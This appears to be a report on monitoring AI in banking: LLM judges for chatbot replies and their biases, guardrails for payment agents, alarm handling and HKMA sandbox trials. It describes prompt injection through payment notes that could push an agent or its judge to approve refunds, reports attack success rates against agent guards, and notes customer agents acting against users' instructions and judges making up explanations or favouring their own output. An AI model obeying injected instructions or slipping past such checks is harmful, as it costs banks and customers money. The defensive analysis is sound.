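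An AI judge agrees much more closely with human graders when it has precise criteria. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had LLMs build financial models, such as the valuation of a takeover, and asked people with financial training to grade the results on ten tasks. The AI judge's grades had a correlation of 0.20 with the human grades when it had only general scoring instructions, and 0.63 when it had a detailed rubric for each type of task.

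The judge also needs evidence. Without the refund policy, it can assess only whether the reply sounds plausible, and a full refund for a first request sounds plausible. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) similarly notes that a model answering banking questions has to look up interest rates, balances and policies because they change often. The judge therefore receives the current policy and the tool log, a record of the data the chatbot retrieved and the actions it took. A calculator also lets the judge recompute totals, as *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) suggests for financial reports.

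In this case the judge marks the figures, relevance and tone as correct and the refund statement as wrong. The average is 75%, so a bank that sends every reply scoring above 70% would send this one. Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide severe failures. The bank could avoid this by requiring every reply to comply with the policy, whatever its average score.

Many judges return a score or a probability for each criterion, and the bank has to choose a threshold. Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's filters for chatbot replies identified made-up content with over 95% accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies, and 1,000 of a bank's 50,000 monthly replies contain a serious error. The judge stops 950 of the errors along with 2,450 correct replies, so only 28% of the replies it stops are wrong. A looser threshold might stop 700 errors and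 490 correct replies. If each needless stop costs €3 in staff time, the better threshold depends on the cost of an error:

| Threshold | Errors missed | Correct replies stopped | Total cost at €10 per error | Total cost at €100 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 2,450 | €7,850 | €12,350 |
| Loose | 300 | 490 | €4,470 | €31,470 |

When a reply fails, the software can block it and have the chatbot try again, pass the conversation to an employee, or send the reply anyway and log the problem. Logging is enough for a clumsy sentence. The overdraft reply promises money, so the software should block it and return the judge's finding to the chatbot, which drafts a new reply offering €15. If that one fails too, an employee should take over. The judge's written explanation is useful here, but Payzun and colleagues advise treating such explanations as evidence rather than truth, since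 judges sometimes make them up.

The bank should keep a record whichever action it takes. *System Observability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, lists the minimum to record: user inputs, model outputs, calls to other software, and information that crosses trust boundaries.

### Rules, small classifiers and judges compared

An LLM judge is the slowest and most expensive way to check a reply. A bank can also use fixed rules or a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. A newer option is the typed decision model, usually an LLM retrained to return a probability for each of a few fixed answers instead of writing text. The figures below come from studies with different tasks and hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

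| Check | Typical delay | Cost per million checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost none | Close to zero | Only problems that someone wrote a rule for |
| Small classifier | 0.02–0.07 seconds | $0.17–$14 | Problems similar to its training examples |
| Typed decision model | 0.3–2.9 seconds | $20–$200 | Any question with a fixed set of answers |
| LLM judge | 2.8–5.8 seconds | $310–$7,280 | Anything a rubric can describe |

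The classifier costs come from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025). The last two rows come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which timed eight typed decision models and five LLM judges released in 2026.

At these prices, judging all 50,000 monthly replies would cost between about $15 and $365, which is trivial for a bank. The delay matters more, because customers notice a wait of several seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that checks every request and response. The target was to finish nine out of ten checks in under 0.1 seconds, and the median check took about 0.02 seconds. Guards that make several LLM calls are far too slow to check every message. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a test on simulated robots, they added between 8 and 23 seconds per task.

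Extra reasoning doesn't always make a guard more accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that returns only a label. The label-only guard was more accurate at checking responses, and it took 0.07 seconds instead of about 10.

In the overdraft case, though, the simple checks would probably fail. A rule that every amount in a reply must appear in the account record would pass this reply, because €45 appears there. So would a classifier trained to catch abusive or off-topic text. A rule against promising refunds above €15 would work, but only if someone had thought of it in advance.

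Many systems therefore run the checks in sequence, with rules first, then a classifier, and a larger model for the doubtful cases. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a small classifier settled 80% of requests by itself. But on unfamiliar data, small classifiers were often confidently wrong, so those requests never reached the larger model. A bank can limit this risk by sending the larger model every reply that mentions money, plus a random sample of the rest.

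A bank can also train a classifier to find made-up statements. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a detector that is repeatedly retrained on reviewed replies. People review the replies it flags, and a strong general LLM reviews the ones it passes. The most useful training examples are correct replies that the detector flagged, since they help it learn to recognize unusual but accurate answers.

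### How often judges agree with experts

At NatWest, the judge agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on factual criteria such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. Atreya and colleagues conclude that automated checks are reliable for content, but that people may need to review emotionally sensitive cases.

Even the higher figures need some caution. If experts pass 80% of conversations, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 80% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

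κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the experts each pass 80% of conversations, they will agree by chance on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 79% gives a kappa of only 0.34, while 92% gives 0.75. Atreya and colleagues report neither kappa nor the number of conversations that the experts rated, so it is hard to tell how good the judge was at finding bad conversations.

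*Judge's Verdict* (2025) collected three human ratings for each of 1,994 general items and found an average kappa of 0.80 between the raters. Several LLM judges came close to that level, though the result may not hold for a bank's conversations.

Agreement is lower on matters of taste. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), five finance professionals and ten experienced investors each judged ten examples per task. When choosing between two pieces of personal financial advice, they agreed with the LLM judge 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When picking the best of several market commentaries, they agreed 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

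A judge can also score work too highly. On ten tasks, the human graders in *FrontierFinance* gave GPT-5.4's work an average of 71% and Opus 4.6's work 62%. The judge gave them 88% and 83% across all 25 tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently scored LLMs' work higher than people did. A bank that gave the judge the same pass mark as its human reviewers would therefore approve too many replies. It should have people grade some replies and use those grades to set the judge's pass mark.

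Most of these judges are no longer current. Lukassen and colleagues tested older and newer judges on the same pairs of answers to 439 real user questions. The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, picked the better answer 56% and 65% of the time, while five judges from 2026 picked it 72% to 80% of the time. Some of the answers labelled worse may have been just as good, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

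Even with these figures, the bank needs to test the judge on replies from its own system. It would be better to plant an error in each of 200 correct replies, for example by changing a refund from €15 to €45, than to use a random sample. If 2% of replies contain a serious error, a random sample of 200 will include only about four. If the judge catches 180 of the planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of this kind is probably between 85% and 94%. The bank also needs to run the judge on the 200 original replies to count the false alarms.

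### Biases and how to test for them

A judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. The basic test is to alter something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts also change when the judge receives exactly the same text twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract that effect:

excess = share of verdicts unchanged on a plain repeat − share unchanged after the alteration

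If 97% of verdicts stay the same on a repeat and 91% stay the same after the alteration, the excess is 6 percentage points.

**Position bias** is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the two answers tests for it. The excess was 37 and 21 points for the two older LLM judges but at most 6 for those from 2026. All eight typed decision models still had the bias. A bank can remove it by asking with the answers in each order and averaging the two probabilities.

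**Length bias** can favour either longer or shorter answers. All five of the 2026 judges were less likely to choose the better answer after the researchers padded it with extra words, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers and one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones. A bank should therefore pad both good and bad replies when it tests its judge.

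Tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The 2026 LLM judges were biased by tone too. This is a concern for banks because their chatbots often have to answer upset customers sympathetically.

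*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines **self-preference** as a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. Higher scores alone don't prove self-preference, because the judge's own answers may be better. A bank can check by having experts grade the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own model's replies an average of 88 and a rival's 80, while experts give them 82 and 81. The gap is 8 points in the judge's scores and 1 point in the experts', so the judge's self-preference is about 7 points.

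Krumdick and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as their judge and found significant bias towards its own work, so they left Sonnet out of one comparison. *Judging the Judges* found that such preferences varied between models, and that judges didn't always favour models from their own family. Payzun and colleagues recommend using several judges from different families, although these can still miss the same problems and agree on a wrong answer.

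Lukassen and colleagues tested judges only on comparisons between two answers, but a judge that checks a live chatbot usually grades one reply at a time. Position bias doesn't arise with a single reply, but the other biases might. To test for them, the bank could take the faulty overdraft reply, add two sentences of sympathy or an invented reference to a policy clause, and check that the judge still fails it.

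### Checking what an agent does

An agent can take actions as well as write replies. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose LLM agents carry out payments that customers request in ordinary language. A system that checks an agent needs to examine the agent's steps as well as its final message. Payzun and colleagues note that a correct-looking answer can hide an unsafe step.

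Suppose the overdraft chatbot can now make refunds itself. The simplest control is a list of permitted tools. The agent can look up the customer's account, read the fee policy and refund a fee, but it has no tool for sending money elsewhere. Ordinary software enforces the list, so enforcement doesn't depend on an LLM's judgment.

Spending limits work in the same way. The software rejects any refund above €15 and any second refund to the same customer within a year. It also needs a limit across all customers, because an agent that wrongly refunded €15 to each of 10,000 customers would cost the bank €150,000 without breaking either rule. If the bank normally makes 100 such refunds a day, the software might pause the agent at 200.

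Detecting when an agent departs from its approved task is harder, because each action may be permitted on its own. The agent might open another customer's account, or make a refund without first reading the policy. Fixed rules can catch both by comparing customer numbers and checking the order of steps. Less predictable departures require a judge with access to the original request, the actions so far and the next action.

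*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with LLM judges. Before each action, rules score the user's request, the permission the action needs, the amounts involved, the facts in the record and the order of steps. The highest of these scores becomes the action's risk score, between 0 and 1. If the last five risk scores add up to more than 1, a stronger judge reviews the action. Otherwise, a cheaper one does. For example, if two account look-ups score 0.1 each and an unchecked refund scores 0.6, the total is 0.8 and the cheaper judge reviews the refund. A second unchecked refund would bring the total to 1.4 and go to the stronger judge.

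The judge can approve the action, block it or mark it as uncertain. If the action is marked uncertain, the agent receives the warning signs and can refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue. The team tested the system on 107 legitimate cases and 107 attacks in areas such as lending and insurance.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Written compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
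| FinHarness with both judges | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness with only the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted version of GuardAgent | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Adapted version of InferAct | 0.9% | 8.4% |

The last two guards stopped nearly every attack, but with them the agent approved only nine of the 107 legitimate cases. When a vendor claims to block 99% of attacks, a bank should therefore also ask what share of legitimate cases is still approved. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and approved fewer than half of the legitimate cases even without an added guard, so the comparison between the guards is more informative than the absolute rates.

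The timing of the check also matters. When FinHarness reviewed actions after they happened, the agent approved more legitimate cases (46.7%), but 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The money may be gone by the time a late check finds a bad transfer.

Customers now have their own agents, which the bank did not build and has fewer ways to check. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), leading US banks have found unapproved agents in customer accounts, some acting against their users' instructions. A bank has no record of what the customer asked such an agent to do, so it can't tell whether a payment matches the request. Many banks give certain AI tools read-only access to account data. Jonathan Gould, the US Comptroller of the Currency, said banks are also using AI to defend against these agents, according to Scripps News' *AI agents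 could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (2026).

### Instructions hidden in the data

An agent that handles overdraft questions reads text from many people, including the notes that strangers attach to payments. A note could contain an instruction to the agent, such as to approve a refund. This is called prompt injection. It can work because an LLM receives its developer's instructions and the outside data as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction wherever it appears.

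In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, because LLMs have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which all 13 models were vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding.

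An LLM judge has the same weakness. If it reads the payment note, the hidden instruction could affect the verdict as well as the refund. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the evidence it needs. For the overdraft reply, that means the dates, the balances and the bank's policy, but not the notes.

David C recommends limits that don't rely on an LLM, and passes on the principle that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who sends a payment cannot order a refund, so an agent that has read the stranger's note should not be able to issue one without approval from elsewhere. David C also advises logging failed actions, since attackers usually need several attempts. If an injection misleads both the agent and the judge, the software that enforces the spending limit will still reject any refund above €15.

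## What should happen when the monitor raises an alarm?

A bank with many models should expect most of its alarms to be false, even if each check is fairly accurate. Suppose it tracks five measures on each of 200 models every day, which makes 1,000 checks. Each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. One real fault appears each day, and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it. The bank then gets about ten false alarms a day for every 0.9 true ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is

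0.9 / (0.9 + 10) = 8%, or about one in twelve.

If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, staff spend about 22 hours a day on alarms, including 20 on false ones. This assumes one real fault a day, which is a lot. If a fault appears only once every five days, about one alarm in 57 is real.

### Reducing false alarms, and what it costs

A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a day across 1,000 checks, the bank would allow each check a 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.005% chance. It would then get a false alarm about once every twenty days, but real faults would also have to cross the stricter threshold. If the measure follows a bell curve, a check that detected 90% of faults before the correction would detect only 39% of them on a given day.

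*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested this correction on US census data over simulated 30-day periods. The paper says the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results don't support that, since they list identical counts with and without it. The comparison between detectors is more useful. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of the planted shifts. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts.

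Another remedy is to wait for alarms on two consecutive days. If the two checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, or one false alarm every ten days across all 1,000 checks. A lasting fault would still trigger both alarms 81% of the time, so about nine in ten of these double alarms would be real. Waiting delays the response by a day, which matters little for a credit model but a lot for an agent that is paying out refunds. It also prevents fewer false alarms if the checks share data. Two consecutive 20-day averages have 19 days in common, so a chance fluctuation that triggers today's alarm will probably trigger tomorrow's too.

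Grouping related alarms cuts the work without changing the error rate. If an income feed that supplies 40 models breaks, the bank might get 40 alarms within an hour, and one person should look at the feed. But that person might repair the feed, close all 40 alarms, and overlook a separate fault in one of the models. Naveed and colleagues list merging such alarms as an open problem. Tracing a fault to its cause was the most common difficulty in their review, with 31 of the 94 sources reporting it.

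The bank can also rank alarms by expected loss, which is the chance that an alarm is real multiplied by the loss if it is. A 5% chance of a fault that costs €200,000 a day has an expected loss of €10,000 a day, so it should take priority over a 50% chance of one that costs €2,000 a day, where the expected loss is €1,000. The bank can roughly estimate the chance from past alarms of the same type, which is better than treating every PSI above 0.25 as equally urgent. But this ranking puts alarms about bias against a small group near the bottom, because most of the loss falls on customers rather than the bank, so these alarms need a separate queue.

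### Two monitors for trading and fraud

Aldridge and Krawciw measured the trade-off between speed and false alarms by planting faults in a simulated trading system and a simulated fraud model. Their monitors track regret, the loss from acting on an estimated cost instead of the actual one.

Suppose the net cost of a trade is equally likely to be anything from −€2 (a gain) to €1. The average is −€0.50, so a trader who knows only the average always trades and gains €0.50 on average. A trader who knew each cost in advance would skip the losing trades and gain €0.67 on average, counting each skipped trade as zero. The regret is the difference, €0.17.

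Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves that regret depends on how costs and decisions move together. Let c be the cost, μ its average, and π(c) the best decision at that cost. Let c_s = μ + s(c − μ) be the cost with its variation scaled down to a fraction s. Then

Regret = −∫₀¹ [Cov(c_s, π(c_s)) / s] ds ≤ −Cov(c, π(c))

In the example, π is 1 for trading and 0 for skipping. While s is below one third, the scaled cost never rises above zero, so the decision never changes and the covariance is zero. Adding up the covariance over the remaining values of s gives a regret of €0.17. The plain covariance on the right is €0.33, an upper bound on the regret. If decisions change linearly with costs, regret is exactly half the plain covariance.

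A change in this quantity can mean that a system has started reacting to costs differently from the version the bank approved. The bank can estimate the quantity from recorded costs and decisions, or by replay, which means rerunning each decision at different cost levels while keeping the other inputs fixed. Replay is more precise because it removes the noise from those other inputs, but vendors' contracts do not yet routinely allow it. Neither method requires access to the system's internal workings.

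The trading simulation ran for 500 periods. A system chose the size of each position, within a fixed limit, and traded a little less when costs were high. From period 300 it reacted to costs six times as strongly. This change did not break the limit and would not necessarily have reduced profits. The monitor used the last 20 periods and raised an alarm when regret rose more than four standard deviations above its earlier average. The replay version raised the alarm 7 periods after the change, and the passive version took 55.

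The fraud simulation used 500 batches of 1,000 payments, about 4% of them fraudulent. A missed fraud cost ten times as much as a wrongly declined payment, so the model declined any payment with a fraud probability above 9.1%. After batch 300, a retrained version of the model wrongly treated one group of customers as riskier. This group made 30% of the payments and represented people with a legally protected characteristic. The simulation then adjusted the model to keep the total decline rate at 12.5%, as a bank might after retraining. The share of the group's genuine payments that the model declined rose from 11% to 25%, while for everyone else it fell to 5%.

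Total regret hardly changed, so the fraud monitor tracked the ratio of regret to its upper bound. For a wrongly declined payment with a predicted fraud probability of p, this ratio is

0.1 / (1.1 × p)

The ratio is 0.91 if the model's predicted probability was 10%, just above the cut-off, and 0.30 if it was 30%. A falling ratio therefore suggests that the model is making more confident mistakes. In the simulation, the ratio fell from 0.769 to 0.745, and the alarm came 13 batches after the change. Checks on total regret, the overall decline rate and fraud losses raised no alarm in the remaining 200 batches. Nobody had to specify in advance which group to monitor. After the alarm, an analyst could calculate the ratio for different groups and find that it had dropped to 0.58 for the affected one.

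Aldridge and Krawciw repeated both simulations with different settings, 30 times each. The table shows what happened as they tightened the trigger, using replay for the trading system. It gives false alarms as a share of the checks made before the fault.

| Trigger (standard deviations) | Trading: average delay | Trading: false alarms | Fraud: faults detected | Fraud: average delay | Fraud: false alarms |
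|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 periods | 2.3% | 100% | 18 batches | 0.4% |
| 4 | 5.5 periods | 1.0% | 100% | 35 batches | 0.0% |
| 5 | 8.3 periods | 0.3% | 80% | 83 batches | 0.0% |

The replay monitor detected the trading fault in every run, while the passive monitor took about three times as long. Raising the alarm threshold reduced detection much more for fraud than for trading. When the planted bias was a third weaker, the fraud monitor's detection rate was 83% at three standard deviations, 43% at four and 13% at five. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a threshold of three for fraud, because undetected discrimination can break the law, and four for trading. At four, the trading monitor's false-alarm rate is about 1%, the same as in the opening example, so a bank running 1,000 such checks a day would still get about ten false alarms daily.

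These results show that the monitors can detect the faults their designers had in mind, under conditions the designers chose. Nobody has validated the monitors on production data. Each simulation had a single abrupt change in otherwise stable data, and real markets are less stable. In the trading example, regret is half the system's sensitivity to cost multiplied by the variance of costs. If the standard deviation of costs doubled, regret would roughly quadruple even though the system had not changed. The planted fault raised regret by a factor of 4.7, so the monitor could easily mistake a turbulent month for a fault.

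The fraud simulation also showed whether each payment was fraudulent, including declined ones. A real bank would have to wait weeks for customers to dispute payments, and investigate a sample of declined ones, before it could calculate the ratio. If the bank already knew which group to watch, a simpler comparison of decline rates would be faster. The group made about 290 genuine payments per batch, and the fault added about 40 declines to the usual 32. Chance would rarely add more than 11, so the comparison would probably detect the change in the first batch. The more elaborate monitor is mainly useful for groups that the bank has not thought to check.

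### Alerts that nobody acts on

People tend to stop responding to alarms when most of them are false. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers complained about false alarms more than about any other problem with data errors. One described people "getting bombed with these alerts". Some teams silenced alerts and risked missing real drops in performance, and one company was trying to reduce the number of alerts with another model. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), found that engineers on call investigated only a fraction of data-quality alerts. When someone who had set the thresholds left, the next person often couldn't interpret them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that repeated alerts with no clear action lead some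 teams to ignore or disable their monitors. None of this evidence shows how many real faults go unnoticed as a result.

An unread alert can be expensive, as the US stockbroker Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012, although the fault was in ordinary software, not AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still held defective old code. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled, and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460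 million.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up on a monitoring screen. But the screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and could not stop the orders. The account involved had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic stop. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

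The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Every alarm needs a named person to respond, a deadline and an action the bank has agreed in advance. For the credit model, an analyst might have two working days to find the cause, after which the head of lending must restrict the model or record a reason for leaving it alone. A system that can lose $10 million a minute needs an automatic stop, because it could lose $50 million during a five-minute phone call. The law can also set a deadline. Aldridge and Krawciw note that when a US customer disputes an electronic transfer, the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary finding, whether or not its monitor has flagged a problem.

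### Choosing a response

Naveed and colleagues found that the main automatic response, apart from blocking chatbot replies, is to retrain the model. Software usually does this without finding out what caused the problem. The table lists a bank's main options, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate while the model keeps running | The alarm is doubtful or little money is at stake | Any losses continue |
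| Send some cases to people | The model is unreliable on cases the bank can identify | Reviewers may approve by habit |
| Adjust the cut-off | The model ranks cases well but misjudges the overall risk | Approval rates change, perhaps unequally between groups |
| Fall back to a simpler model | The main model is probably faulty | Accuracy is usually lower |
| Retrain | Customers or risks have changed for good | The new model may learn from faulty data |
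| Switch off | Losses are growing quickly | Customers lose a service |

**Human review** is manageable if the bank can pick out the doubtful cases. Reviewing 500 of the month's 10,000 applications, at ten minutes each, would take loan officers about 83 hours. But the officers have to be willing to disagree with the model. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing debt cases tended to do slightly worse when they received a wrong AI recommendation than those who worked without one. Experience may not help. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even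 after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the model. Human review did not prevent discrimination in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one. An earlier account of the study from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored the advice, which suggests that they were not simply approving it by habit.

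*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overruling it does not harm their careers. A target for cases per hour can penalize reviewers who overrule the system, because disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. A bank could also add 50 invented applications with known errors to the 500 that reviewers check each month. If they catch only 20 of the errors, the review provides much less protection than the bank thinks.

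**Adjusting the cut-off** suits the recession example, in which every borrower's risk doubled but the model still ranked borrowers correctly. If the bank used to approve applicants with a predicted risk of up to 20%, it could lower the cut-off to 10%, because a predicted risk of 10% now means a true risk of 20%. The change takes minutes and is easy to reverse, but it won't help if the model has started ranking borrowers in the wrong order.

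**Falling back to a simpler model** makes sense only if the alarm is likely enough to be real. Suppose the main model is 92% accurate when healthy and 80% accurate when faulty, and the simpler model is 88% accurate. If one alarm in twelve is real, the main model's expected accuracy after an alarm is

(11/12) × 92% + (1/12) × 80% = 91%.

Switching to the simpler model at every alarm would therefore reduce accuracy. The bank should investigate first, and switch once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above one in three. It also has to keep the simpler model working. The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* found it hard to keep track of many backup versions. A backup that uses the same broken income feed offers little protection, and Knight's experience shows the danger of returning to old code that nobody has tested recently.

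**Retraining** is the right response to a lasting change in the market, but automatic retraining can make a data fault permanent. In the earlier example of a broken feed, annual incomes in the monthly field moved 270 people into the top income band, which normally had 1,000. Suppose the real high earners default at 2% and the 270 misplaced people at 5%. A model retrained on these records would learn a default rate of 2.6% for high earners, and would still overestimate their risk after engineers repaired the feed. If the bank also updated its reference data, the monitor would compare new records with the faulty ones and the alarm would stop. Similarly, retraining a fraud model on undetected fraud labelled as genuine teaches it to approve more of that fraud.

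The bank should find the cause of the alarm before it retrains the model, and test the new model on data it knows is clean. It should also compare the new model's decisions with the old one's, group by group. In Aldridge and Krawciw's fraud simulation, a retrained model introduced bias even though its overall decline rate looked normal.

A bank that switches off a fraud model still has to approve or block payments. In August 2025, PayPal's fraud filter reportedly failed and let unchecked direct debits through to banks. German banks responded by blocking PayPal payments worth more than €10 billion, according to a newspaper report cited in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. A banking source gave Reuters a lower estimate, between hundreds of millions and billions. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze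 ‘billions’ in transactions* reported that online merchants had to wait for their money.

Supervisors want banks to be able to switch a model off, but the bank has to decide when to do so. Suppose it handles a million payments a day, worth €50 million, and its fraud model stops €80,000 of fraud a day. Without the model, blocking every payment would hold up all €50 million, while approving every payment would cost €80,000 a day, and probably more once criminals noticed. If a fault makes the model decline an extra 50,000 genuine payments a day, and each costs the bank €3 in complaints and lost business, the fault costs €150,000 a day. Switching the model off and approving every payment is then cheaper than leaving it on. While the model is off, fixed rules could limit the losses, for example by holding only large payments to new recipients for a person to check.

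## What do banks run today, and what has it shown?

Banks publish much about the AI they use, but little about how well they monitor it. The most useful evidence would be a count of the faults a monitor caught, those it missed and the false alarms it raised in live use. A trial on test data is weaker evidence, because someone chose the conditions. A survey shows how many firms say they use a tool, and a company's own account tends to describe a success. A patent application is weaker still, since the company may never have built what it describes.

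Among banks, the best measured result is probably the agreement between NatWest's LLM judge and the bank's experts, although that doesn't measure how many bad conversations the judge missed. Outsiders can test BBVA's method because its performance predictor is open source, but the code doesn't show how well the predictor has worked on the bank's own models.

### Practice across industries

Evidence is also scarce outside banking. Besides the nine sources with a live test, Naveed and colleagues found only 24 others that had tested a monitoring approach or tool, either offline or under controlled conditions. The evidence on generative AI comes mostly from outside academic journals and is largely vendors' claims. The team cites an earlier health care review by Andersen and colleagues that also found little empirical evidence on monitoring.

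To find these sources, the team began with 7,186 search results, kept 60 after reading the full texts, and found another 34 by following references. It included an approach only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of real deployment. Academic prototypes that nobody meant to run therefore do not explain the low share of live tests.

The review also excluded sources not in English and industry material whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors. If a vendor's terms forbid such comparisons, a bank choosing between two monitoring products may have to compare them itself. Banks' unpublished internal tests don't appear in the review either.

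The review divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, an agent's planning and tool use, the computers that run everything, and the business process that uses the results. Most monitoring takes place at the prediction layer, and no source covered the whole system, which makes faults hard to trace. For example, if a chatbot looks up a policy document and then quotes the wrong refund limit, it may have retrieved last year's policy or misread the current one. A monitor that grades only the reply will find the error but won't show whether the bank needs to replace a document or change the chatbot.

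The business layer shows whether a change is worth acting on. For example, a recommendation model's measured accuracy can stay the same while its users become less satisfied.

### Hong Kong's first trials

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has made AI that checks other AI an explicit theme of its trials. Banks can test generative AI in a controlled setting through its GenA.I. Sandbox, run with the technology hub Cyberport. According to the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025), participants also get free computing resources and feedback from the HKMA.

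The first group of trials covered 15 uses of AI at ten banks, chosen from more than 40 submissions. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes what the banks learned. Most of the report is about building and testing models before launch, but two of the cases are relevant to monitoring.

One bank trained a small language model to find investment opportunities in financial news. An LLM judge compared successive versions of the model on 500 test articles. It preferred the second version's analyses to the first's 60% of the time. It preferred the third version to the second in just over 70% of cases for its logic and 69% for its coverage of industries. With 500 articles, chance would rarely produce a figure above 55%, so the judge was responding to a real difference between the versions.

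It is less clear whether the later versions were better for an investor. The case study reports no grades from human experts, and the small model had learned from an LLM's written reasoning. An LLM judge might give higher scores to such answers because they resemble its own.

The other case is closer to a metamodel. A bank used generative AI to decide whether information found during a money-laundering check was about its customer or someone else. The model could also answer "not sure", but it used this answer badly because its training data contained few ambiguous cases. The bank therefore set a threshold on the model's uncertainty and sent cases above it to compliance experts, then used their decisions to improve the model.

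This design is simple and sensible, but the HKMA reports no results for it. Assessing it requires the share of cases that went to the experts and the error rate among the rest. Suppose the model used to make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the bank now sends the 100 most doubtful cases to experts. The threshold works very well if those 100 cases contain 40 of the errors, but it is useless if they contain only five, which is what a random choice would achieve.

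### The second cohort and its results

In October 2025 the HKMA (2025) announced a second cohort of 27 use cases, chosen from more than 60 proposals and involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners. It described "A.I. vs. A.I." as a defining theme of the cohort, with examples such as automated quality checks on the output of other AI systems. Some banks would also use AI to attack their own defences with deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of a person). Trials were to begin in early 2026.

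The results came out on 15 October 2026, together with new supervisory guidance. More than 60% of the use cases explored AI agents, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches 'ART' Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. The HKMA also published a report on the cohort, which includes good practice in using AI to counter AI, according to *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢* on the news site HK01. However, the headline results cover how well the banks' AI tools performed, and include no detection rate for a system that checks another AI system.

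Several banks have released their own figures, which appear in Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. The table combines them with the results in The Standard.

| Trial | Published result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
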